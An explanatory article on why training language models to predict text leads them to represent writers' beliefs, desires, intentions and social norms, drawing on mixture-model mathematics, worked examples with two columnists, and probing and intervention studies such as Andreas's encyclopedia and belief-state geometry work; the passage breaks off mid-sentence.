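# Why Predicting Text Leads Language Models to Represent Writers' Beliefs, Goals and Norms

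## Next-token prediction and the people who wrote the text

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text. It acquires much of its command of language and facts by working through an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and predicting at each point what comes next. Several researchers have argued that a program cannot predict human writing well without inferring something about the writers, including what they believe, what they want and what they regard as acceptable. If these researchers are right, a model that has only ever processed text contains a good deal of information about human minds and human standards. That would not establish whether the model holds any of those standards itself.

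### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Given the tokens so far, called the context, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is usually written p(next token | context), where the bar means "given". To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

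Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their simplified model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the writer's next word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Loss therefore measures surprise, and it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms.

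Prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the average of these figures over a whole text. After "all", the same model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "our" only 0.04. If the text reads "all the", the two losses are 0.82 and 0.26, and their average is 0.54. If it reads "all our", they are 0.82 and 3.22, and the average is 2.02. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 1.7 for "all the" and 7.5 for "all our". A model that divided its probability evenly among five tokens at every step would have a perplexity of exactly five, so perplexity can be read as a count of equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models that split text into tokens differently, because the loss is averaged over tokens.

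A reader who recognises the title of Douglas Adams's novel in "So long, and thanks for" would assign nearly all the probability to "all" as the next word, then "the", then "fish". Someone thanking colleagues at a leaving party might well write "your help" instead. The likely next word depends on who is writing and what they are trying to do.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes them so that the tokens the writers chose would have received higher probabilities. The model always predicts the next token from the writer's actual words, even where it would have predicted different ones. Nobody labels the writer's mood or opinions, so the only feedback comes from the text.

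Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave people much the same task around 1950, asking them to guess a passage letter by letter. In the example Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the player needs most help at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations would fit. After that help, the player can often finish the word alone. Much of what makes text predictable is spelling, grammar and stock phrasing, which have little to do with anybody's beliefs.

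### Base models and assistants

Developers call this stage pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may not answer a question it is given. Jurafsky and Martin describe two such failures from early work on GPT, OpenAI's series of models. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given an instruction to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced an English sentence about the small dog crossing the road. Both outputs make some sense as predictions. A request for a simple explanation, for example, could easily be one line in a list of similar requests.

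Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people or another model compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred one. Finally, developers train it on problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and reinforce the correct solutions.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result in terms of personas, which are characters that a model has learned to simulate from its training text. A persona can be a real person, a fictional figure or a type of forum user. The Assistant is the persona whose replies a post-trained model produces in conversation. Developers have also obtained a rudimentary assistant from a base model without post-training, by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request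 so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation.

Base models are clearer evidence of what prediction teaches than finished assistants are. A finished assistant may behave considerately because of the text it learned from or because of the preferences of the people who rated its answers, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

### What a text leaves unsaid

If someone deletes the star ratings from a shopping site's customer reviews and keeps the words, the rating becomes a latent variable, a quantity that shapes the text without appearing in it. A customer who gave one star and a customer who gave five may both begin "I bought this jacket in March and the zip", but they will continue differently. If earlier sentences reveal that the customer is annoyed, a predictor that detects the annoyance will predict the rest more accurately. The star rating is only a rough measure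 of the customer's attitude, but researchers can look it up afterwards to check whether a model inferred it.

Michael Bratman's 1987 account of action offers more precise terms for a writer's state of mind: beliefs, desires and intentions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) restates the distinction in a form that suits a statistical model. A belief is a person's picture of how the world currently is, which can be written as probabilities over its possible states. A desire is a weighting or ordering of possible future states, and an intention is about how to act to reach one of them. Bratman separated intentions from desires because intentions commit a person. The customer can want both to keep the jacket and to return it, but cannot sensibly intend both. In the review, the customer believes that the zip is badly made, wants other shoppers to avoid the same trouble, and intends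 to warn them.

In a story, the characters have their own beliefs and goals, in addition to the writer's. Marks and colleagues show a continuation by the base model underlying Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Linda hopes her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior post. David has been quietly pursuing the same post and gives her a lukewarm reference. To keep such a story coherent, a model has to track what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and what kind of story the author is telling.

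A social norm is a shared standard of what is appropriate in a given situation, usually unwritten. Unlike beliefs and desires, which individuals hold, a norm belongs to a group, and it differs from a habit because people disapprove of those who break it. One of Andreas's examples depends on a norm. In a story that a GPT-3 model completed, Syd has forgotten to pack lunch, eats the one that Lou left in the work freezer, and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The story never states that eating a colleague's lunch is wrong, but Syd's cover-up makes little sense unless it is.

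### Finding out what a network represents

A neural network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its successive layers transform to produce a prediction. A network represents something, such as the writer's attitude, when these numbers carry information about it in a form that the rest of the network can use. Researchers have two standard tests for this, and a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas recounts, includes a version of both.

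Radford's group trained a small language model on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. They found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. Its activation alone predicted whether the rating was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. Inferring a property from activations in this way is called probing. More often, researchers train a simple classifier on many activations at once, together with the correct labels. Belinkov (2022) reviews the method's wide use and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*.

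A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The researchers supplied the labels, so the classifier may have found a pattern that plays no part in the network's own computation. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this concern in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* and found that models can encode properties that their task does not require.

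Experimenters can address the gap by intervening, which means changing the activations directly and observing whether the output changes as predicted. When Radford's group held the sentiment unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly. This is much better evidence than the 92 per cent figure that the model uses the unit. However, ordinary text may seldom hold the unit at an extreme value, so the result shows that the unit can steer the output but leaves some doubt about how much it normally does. Probing and causal intervention are both still among the core methods in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026).

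### The thesis and its origins

Writers' word choices depend partly on what they believe, want, intend and consider acceptable. A model that inferred these mental states from the context would therefore predict the next words better. Training favours whatever improves prediction, so a model trained on enough human writing should learn to represent these states and use them.

The idea took its current form in the last months of 2022. In September, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators", which treats a GPT model as something that can play out many characters without being any of them. In October, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example on a podcast, Greenberg (2022), *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* On the last page of a detective novel, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that a system that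 regularly gets such words right must have understood something significant about the plot, and added that "understanding" is nebulous, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts. Andreas's paper followed in December, with a formal model of how writers' mental states produce text and a toy experiment.

Sutskever later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that predicting a token well requires understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it. For human writing, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he thought one could deduce all of these from next-token prediction. In a conversation reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he said that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

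### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the thesis often conflate the claims that models represent writers' minds, that prediction forces them to, and that they therefore share human norms. Someone can accept the first claim, which is the weakest, and reject the other two.

Probes and interventions can test whether a particular network represents writers' minds. Andreas argues that current models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence what the models generate. Andreas expressly denies that this makes the models human-like in any general sense. The sentiment unit supports Andreas's claim for one simple attitude in one small model, but it falls far short of showing that a network tracks what David wants and Linda does not know.

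No single discovery inside a network can show that prediction forces a model to represent minds, because a network might represent a writer's attitude even if it could have reached the same loss another way. The detective novel example makes the claim look stronger than it is. The culprit's name is one word in a very long text, so a model that got it wrong every time would have almost the same average loss.

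The training objective alone also doesn't reveal what happens inside a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, although a person doing arithmetic is thinking about neither. The post also cites Anthropic researchers' finding that Claude predicts line breaks by tracking its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, a mechanism that would be hard to guess from the task. The post uses these examples to argue against the view that a next-token predictor cannot really think. But they are also a reason not to infer from the objective alone that a language model represents the writer's mind, since the same objective may produce other unexpected mechanisms that don't represent the writer at all.

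The claim about shared norms concerns whether a model endorses them, meaning that it is disposed to act on them by default, even when it loses something by doing so and nobody has asked it to. Representing a norm requires much less. The model that completed the lunch story used information about what colleagues may do with each other's food to continue an account of someone breaking the rule and hiding it. A good predictor of web text must be able to continue both a sermon and a swindler's email, and knowing what honest people expect helps with both. But it cannot hold the preacher's standards and the swindler's contempt for them at the same time, and the loss is calculated the same way for both writers' words.

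## The argument that good prediction requires inferring the writer

The argument begins with a point about probability that applies to any predictor of text, human or machine. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who produce text differ in what they believe, want and regard as acceptable.
2. These differences affect the words they go on to write.
3. The words they have already written carry evidence about these differences.
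4. Therefore the best predictor uses the earlier words to weigh hypotheses about the writer, and predicts what each likely writer would put next.

Few people would dispute the first premise, although programs generate some web text. The second premise holds much more strongly for some words than for others. A writer's politics may decide whether "relief" or "avoidance" follows "tax", but almost everyone who writes "in accordance" writes "with" next.

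The evidence in the third premise can build up quickly or slowly. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) describe a predictor as becoming less uncertain about a text's language, then its genre, then its author and attitude. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial texts from two sources. Both sources used filler words, but one mentioned only a Mr. Dursley and the other only a Mr. Wonka. A trained network was unsure which name would follow "Mr." until a name had appeared in the text, and after that it was confident. Telling apart two writers who use the same words in slightly different proportions takes much more text.

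### The mixture formula

The step to the conclusion is mathematical. Let z stand for a hypothesis about the writer, such as "an annoyed customer" or "a satisfied customer". The best prediction is then:

p(x_next | context) = Σ_z p(x_next | z, context) × p(z | context)

- p(x_next | context) is the model's output.
- p(x_next | z, context) is the probability that a writer of kind z, having written this context, would put that token next.
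- p(z | context) is the probability that a writer of kind z wrote the context.
- Σ_z means multiplying these last two probabilities for each kind of writer and adding up the results.

Statisticians call this a mixture. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels its two factors "condition on the latent" and "infer latent", and a predictor has to do both. The inference follows Bayes' rule: p(z | context) is proportional to p(z), the share of such writers in the training text, multiplied by p(context | z), the probability that such a writer would have produced the context. The weights change with every token, so the prediction adapts to the text, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) caution in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* against reading the mixture as a fixed average.

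Ortega and colleagues also show why training favours this formula. The average loss over all the writers is lowest when the predictor's probabilities match the overall distribution of text, which is the mixture. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) expresses the excess loss of any other predictor as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no predictor working from the same context can beat the mixture on average.

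This result concerns a predictor's outputs, which an impossibly large table listing the right probabilities for every context could also produce. Whether a real network must represent writers to produce them is a separate question. The mathematics also doesn't require z to be a mind. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar, where a predictor that saw only the last few words might continue with "three course menu". The word "bar" might directly affect words much later in the document, or the document might have a latent context that affects all its words. The paper assumes a latent context, but either description could fit the same text.

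A hypothesis about the writer is useful because it is compact. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length, so a predictor with limited memory cannot treat each one separately. Riechers and colleagues point out that it can instead group together all the contexts that lead to the same predictions about the rest of the text. "The writer is annoyed", for example, summarises an enormous number of possible openings to a review. But the same reasoning implies a limit on what a model can learn from prediction. If a columnist privately doubts the cause they promote, and the doubt never affects a word, distinguishing that columnist from a sincere one does not improve the model's predictions.

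### A worked example with two writers

Suppose two stock-market columnists supply equal shares of the training text. Each ends every column with a one-word forecast, "up" or "down". One is an optimist who writes "up" with probability 0.9, and the other is a pessimist who writes it with probability 0.2, regardless of what they wrote the day before. A model reads an unsigned series of forecasts by one of them.

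Before the first forecast, each columnist has a probability of 0.5, so the probability of "up" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If the first forecast is "up", Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.55 = 0.818 that the writer is the optimist, which leaves 0.182 for the pessimist. The probability that the second forecast is also "up" is then 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.2 = 0.773. A predictor that ignored the writer would still assign it a probability of 0.55.

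If the first forecast is "down", the probability that the writer is the optimist falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.45 = 0.111. The second forecast is then "up" with probability 0.111 × 0.9 + 0.889 × 0.2 = 0.278.

To find the expected loss on the second forecast, multiply the loss on each word by the chance that the word occurs, and add the results:

- **If the predictor ignores the writer**, the losses are 0.8625 bits for "up" and 1.152 bits for "down". The expected loss is 0.55 × 0.8625 + 0.45 × 1.152 = 0.993 bits.
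- **If it infers the writer from the first forecast**, the expected loss is 0.773 bits after "up" (it equals the probability above only by coincidence) and 0.852 bits after "down". The average is 0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.852 = 0.809 bits.
- **If it knows the writer**, the expected loss is 0.4690 bits for the optimist and 0.7219 bits for the pessimist, which average 0.595 bits.

| Predictor | Probability of "up" on the second forecast | Expected loss |
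|---|---|---|
| Ignores the writer | 0.55 | 0.993 bits |
| Infers the writer from the first forecast | 0.773 after "up", 0.278 after "down" | 0.809 bits |
| Knows the writer | 0.9 for the optimist, 0.2 for the pessimist | 0.595 bits |

One word of evidence reduces the expected loss nearly half as much as a byline would. With two words, the expected loss on the third forecast falls to 0.730 bits.

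Each "up" multiplies the odds that the optimist is writing by 4.5, which is 0.9 divided by 0.2. Each "down" divides them by eight. After five forecasts of "up" in a row, the probability that the optimist is writing is above 0.999. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for documents that depend on a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a biography. In the paper's example, GPT-3 is given the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then assigns "Polish" the highest probability after "Marie Curie was". As the examples accumulate, the weight on each wrong concept shrinks exponentially towards zero, provided that the concepts differ enough in the words they make likely.

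Inferring the writer lowers the loss on average but can raise it in a particular text. One time in ten, the optimist begins with "down". The predictor then gives the pessimist more probability, and its expected loss on the optimist's next forecast is 1.71 bits, compared with 0.89 for a predictor that ignores the writer. Riechers and colleagues found the same effect in transformers trained on flips of variously biased coins. When they gave a network flips of a fair coin, the loss rose at first because any early result suggested a bias. It fell after more flips.

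Not knowing the writer at the start also adds only a limited loss. The mixture gives any text at least p(z) times the probability that its actual writer would have given it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the writer all along by at most log₂(1/p(z)) bits, a standard bound that Ortega and colleagues also cite. The bound is one bit for the two columnists, however long the series, and about 20 bits for one writer among a million equally common ones. A predictor that ignores the columnist loses about 0.4 bits on every forecast, or 40 bits over a hundred.

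Real writers come in more than two types. Riechers and colleagues also analysed coins whose bias can be anything from zero to one, so the predictor can always refine its estimate. The excess loss per flip then roughly halves each time the sequence doubles in length.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions as the hidden variable

Andreas gives z a psychological content by describing how a text comes about in three steps:

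1. A population supplies a person with beliefs B and desires D: (B, D) ~ p_agent.
2. The person forms an intention to communicate something, given those beliefs and desires: I ~ p_intention(· | B, D).
3. The person carries out the intention by producing an utterance: U ~ p_utterance(· | I).

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". A model's training text contains only the utterances. Their overall probability, p(U), is the sum of p_agent(B, D) × p_intention(I | B, D) × p_utterance(U | I) over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. Andreas treats a language model as a smoothed version of p(U). The combination of B, D and I corresponds to z in the mixture formula.

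The customer who believed the jacket's zip was badly made wrote a review to warn other shoppers. If the customer had wanted a refund, the same belief would have led to a letter to the shop. Someone working for a rival company may also intend the same warning and write the same review without ever having touched the jacket. In Andreas's model, beliefs and desires affect the words only through the writer's intention, so text is more direct evidence of what a writer is trying to communicate than of what the writer believes.

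Andreas also suggests how to recognise these states inside a system that has no labelled parts. A belief is a part of the system's state that carries a lot of information about its past observations. A desire is a part that carries little information about those observations but a lot about the system's actions. Andreas acknowledges that this is a simplified theory of why people write. It omits emotion and other mental states, and it doesn't cover text written with no particular communicative aim or generated by automated processes.

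The mixture formula describes an ideal predictor, whereas Andreas's two claims concern real ones. In full, they are:

- **C1:** In predicting the next word, current language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who produced the context, and of other people it mentions.
- **C2:** These representations, once inferred, causally affect the model's predictions, much as a person's own state of mind affects what the person writes.

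Probes provide evidence about C1 and interventions about C2. Andreas collects examples of both from real models, including the sentiment unit. Marks and colleagues go further than "sometimes" in their version of the argument, writing that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals, writing styles and personalities.

Andreas's wording allows for failures, and the paper opens with one. A GPT-3 model from 2022 continued a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. In the continuation, the mother had always made it for the narrator when the narrator was a child. Each sentence is grammatical, but nobody with a consistent picture of their own childhood would write both.

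### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas tested both claims in an artificial world of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals" and "elephants are not small". A committee with equal numbers of three types of author writes an encyclopedia about this world. Type-A authors believe one set of propositions, type-B authors believe another, and type-O authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists propositions that he or she believes. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by a type-A or type-B author does not.

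Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them. The articles had markers for their beginning and end but no information about the author. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries its memory forward in a hidden state, here a list of 512 numbers.

The trained network wrote articles that mostly read as the work of one author. Of its samples, 31 per cent were consistent with a type-A author, 33 per cent with a type-B author and the remaining 36 per cent only with type O, which is close to the committee's even split. However, an article that began as type A and became inconsistent halfway would also count as type O, so this measure cannot distinguish faithful imitation of a confused author from an error by the network.

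To test C1, Andreas trained a linear probe on the network's hidden state at the fifth token of each article. The probe identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy in articles it had not seen, which may be as high as possible. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets of propositions are equal in size and do not overlap, a type-O author's first five propositions would all come from the same set one time in sixteen. In those cases nothing would distinguish the author from a type-A or type-B author, so the best possible accuracy would be 97.9 per cent.

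To test C2, Andreas averaged the hidden states from type-A articles and started the network in that average state. The network then produced type-A propositions 89 per cent of the time and type-O propositions the rest of the time. Setting the hidden state was enough to select an author, even though training had never included an instruction to write as a particular one.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to infer an unlabelled author from next-token prediction alone, and that the inferred author can control what the network writes. But the conditions were favourable, because there were only three kinds of author and their beliefs appeared in the text almost unaltered. These authors also had no purpose in writing. As Andreas notes, people write to achieve something rather than to list facts at random, and their beliefs are too complicated to reduce to a set of propositions.

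### Why false beliefs matter

A predictor that represented only the truth about the world would do badly on much of what people write. Andreas imagines a model that has used grammar and some general knowledge to produce the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If it then happens to pick "sentient", it has to estimate what else a person who believes this would believe in order to plausibly continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Accurate information about root vegetables is little help, and the model can't rely on how often people have made the claim, because hardly anyone has.

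The model can do better only if certain beliefs tend to occur together. A person who thinks rutabagas are sentient may well hold unusual views about other plants and distrust scientists who disagree. Joshi, Rando and colleagues built on Andreas's paper to examine this pattern in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They contrast the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which says most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, with the conspiracy site InfoWars, which says contaminants in the vaccines can trigger cancer. They propose that reliable sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, and that a model can learn to treat them as a group.

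Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with made-up arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, the true meaning might be addition, so that applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5, and the false one subtraction, which gives 1. Seven artificial writers produced equations using four operators, and a small transformer learned to predict them. Three of the writers used every operator in training. The other four never used the last operator, and the researchers then tested which meaning of it the network would predict for each of them.

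When two of the three fully observed writers were reliable throughout and the third was unreliable throughout, the network predicted true answers from a writer who had been reliable on the other three operators and false answers from one who had been unreliable. In another version, each of the three fully observed writers was right about only two operators, with little overlap between them. The network then predicted false answers even from the most reliable of the four writers. The training data included true answers for every operator, but nothing in it connected being right about one operator with being right about another.

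In the version with consistent writers, Joshi and colleagues also trained probes on the network's state just before it gave an answer. The probes recovered the true answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the writer, and the false answer in 79 to 96 per cent. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were correct in at most 48 per cent. The network apparently computed both answers and then selected one according to the writer. But unlike the encyclopedia, each equation began with a token naming its writer, so the network did not have to infer who was writing.

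### Extending the argument to norms

Social norms influence text partly through what people do. Most people pay for their shopping, so most accounts of a trip to the supermarket end with the writer paying. Norms also influence what people think needs explaining. People offer excuses for arriving late to a meeting, but not for arriving on time. They praise a stranger who hands in a lost wallet, but rarely mention the many who have never stolen one. Predicting what follows "I'm so sorry, the train" is easier with information about trains and about the standard of punctuality that makes the apology necessary.

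Standards that vary between groups fit the mixture formula in the same way as beliefs. A diner who writes "I didn't leave a tip" is likely to justify it if the restaurant is in New York, but not if it is in Tokyo, where tipping is not customary. A model that infers the setting and the writer's background can give "because" a suitable probability in each case. The model also needs to represent the local norm to predict what diners who reject it will write, since a New Yorker who is proud of never tipping will probably expect an argument.

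The context doesn't have to reveal standards that nearly everyone shares, because they apply whoever the writer is. In the formula, they form part of p(x_next | z, context) for every z, so a model can learn them once from all its training text. Inferring the individual writer therefore matters less to the argument that models learn widely shared norms than to the argument that they learn a writer's opinions.

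How much text reveals about shared norms is less certain, because people seldom state what their readers already know. Riedl discussed this difficulty in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), which proposed using stories to teach computers social norms and values. News reports of bank robberies concentrate on what made each robbery unusual, so a system that learned from them might never learn what all bank robberies have in common. Riedl noted that stories partly remedy this because they often describe something unexpected in an otherwise ordinary situation, and a reader can work out from the exception what normally happens. Children's books fill some of the remaining gaps by describing routine events such as a visit to the doctor.

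What people leave unsaid is also evidence, but its quality varies. Text contains many traces of norms that people often break and argue about, such as tipping, but very few of norms that nobody breaks or mentions. A predictor also learns from what people choose to write, which may differ from how they behave.

### Why a model of many writers need hold no single belief

The weights in the mixture formula are probabilities about who is writing, not degrees of confidence in what those writers believe. Suppose that only type-A authors believe "elephants are not small". How often a network trained on the encyclopedia asserted it in new articles would depend on how many type-A and type-O authors were on the committee. If type-B authors replaced half of the type-A authors, a newly trained network would assert it less often, even though nothing about elephants had changed.

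Andreas concludes that, in general, when people with incompatible beliefs wrote a model's training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any particular proposition. The beliefs belong to the individuals it represents in a given context.

The model also need not settle on one of those individuals before it starts to write. Suppose a model trained on the two columnists generates a pair of forecasts with no preceding text. It generates "up" first with probability 0.55. That word then counts as evidence for the optimist, so the probability of a second "up" rises to 0.773. The chance of two "ups" is 0.55 × 0.773, or 0.425. The chance is the same if a coin toss selects one columnist to write both forecasts, since the average of 0.9² and 0.2² is also 0.425. The model's forecasts are therefore as consistent as a real columnist's. A model that ignored the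 writer would generate "up" with probability 0.55 each time, and the chance of two "ups" would be only 0.3025.

Later text usually narrows the possibilities further, and a prompt can do the same. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on flips of coins with every possible bias, then searched for prompts to adapt them to particular tasks. Some prompts made a network predict a single coin with a bias of 0.2 almost perfectly. The best of these were strings of numbers that don't correspond to actual flips. No prompt could fully adapt a network to an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. For example, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails is evidence for a fair coin, rather than for an even chance of two coins with opposite biases.

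A model can also keep track of what is true. Many writers try to report the world accurately, so a model with good information about the world will predict them better. The network that Joshi and colleagues trained encoded the true answer even when it was predicting an unreliable writer. But it also encoded the false answer, and it was trained to predict whichever of the two the writer had given.

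## Does low prediction loss force a network to represent writers?

The mixture formula describes what an ideal predictor outputs, but trained networks are not ideal predictors. The claim that low loss forces a network to represent writers could mean any of three things:

- The network's predictions resemble those of a predictor that infers the writer.
- The network's activations carry information about the writer.
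- The network contains a distinct model of the writer, which it reuses for many different predictions.

At the lowest possible loss, the claim about predictions is true by definition. A weak form of the claim about activations follows, because a network computes its predictions from its activations, so any change of writer that alters the predictions must also alter the activations. But this would be true even if the activations distinguished writers only by their likely next word. To find out whether networks represent more than this, researchers have mostly used artificial processes simple enough that the right answer can be calculated.

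### Belief states in a small process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a process that writes 0, then 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1), and repeats. It might produce 011010011. The process has three hidden states: about to write 0, about to write 1, and about to flip the coin. It is an example of a hidden Markov model, a system that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move.

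Someone who starts reading at a random point has to infer the position in the cycle, and each state initially has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a coin flip, because the coin gives 0 only half the time. The process is about to write 1 if the digit was the fixed 0, and 0 if it was a coin flip, so the reader should assign these two states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Shai and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a belief state. It corresponds to p(z | context) in the mixture formula and is unrelated to what a writer believes.

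| Digits so far | About to write 0 | About to write 1 | About to flip | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After 01 and after 10, the next digit is equally uncertain, but the belief states differ. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the following digit is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next digit would therefore lose the information it needs to predict the digit after that.

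A recurrent network such as Andreas's LSTM can access earlier text only through its memory. Mathematically, if it predicts as well as possible, that memory must hold all the information from earlier text that helps predict later text. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it is less clear that the requirement applies, and Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test.

They trained a small transformer on another three-state process, called Mess3. Each belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the belief states together form a fractal. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for every input, then used linear regression to look for a matching two-dimensional pattern in the network's 64-dimensional activations, and they found the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among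 the inputs and repeated the regression, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token prediction, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the information was spread across the layers, and the regression recovered it only from all of them together.

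Training produced a linear representation of the belief states, but low loss does not require one. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the process with the three bits perfectly, even though its activations do not represent the belief states linearly.

### Larger models and separate parts

The researchers tested these networks on the same process they had trained them on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six open language models trained on ordinary data. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one hidden Markov process at a time, using 40 processes in all, 30 of which they had designed themselves. A model had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. Shai and colleagues had suggested that a model must likewise identify the user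 and then that user's current state.

Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues edited the activations to match a different belief state, the predictions shifted towards those the new state implied. Substituting an unrelated belief state did not have this effect.

The same experiment gives some support to the sceptical view that shallow statistics would do nearly as well. The models typically predicted only about as accurately as a formula that looks at the last three to five letters. A probe could also recover much of the belief state from activations produced by letter sequences with no structure beyond neighbouring pairs, so high probe scores need careful controls. For most processes, though, the genuine sequences gave higher scores than these controls, and the activations contained enough information for better predictions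 than the models made. The models therefore carried more than the shallowest statistics, although their accuracy alone would not have shown this.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that transformers tend to represent hidden processes separately. The researchers ran five such processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five sources. A network could track every combination of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 10. The trained networks used about 10, even when they had room for all 242. The researchers then linked the processes so that separate tracking made predictions worse. Early in training the networks still tracked them separately, and they added dimensions only gradually. If language models have the same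 tendency, they might represent a writer's mood separately from the topic, and reuse that representation when the topic changes.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to pairs of simple automata that respond to each other's outputs, somewhat like two people in conversation. A transformer that learned to predict the exchange kept a separate belief state for each automaton. Replacing one of these belief states moved the transformer's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to the expected result, although such steering worked less well for some other processes.

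However, Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process that produces two streams of tokens can be described as two agents interacting, even if no agents exist. So if a network has parts that behave like models of agents, that doesn't establish that agents produced the data, let alone that the parts represent anything psychological.

### What the theorems guarantee

Another approach is to ask whether a network's predictions mathematically determine its activations. If two networks use all their dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities in every context, their final-layer activations must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review this result in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* and prove that it need not hold when the predictions are only close.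 The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two networks' predictions can be as small as you like while no linear transformation relates their activations.

Nielsen and colleagues also found this problem in practice, in image classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models may be closer to the ideal case than the worst-case theorem implies. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the analysis from the final layer to earlier ones, where the guarantee depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress differences between activations.

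Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect activations to hidden variables directly. They suppose that concepts c, such as topic, tense and sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token. Their theorem says that, under certain conditions:

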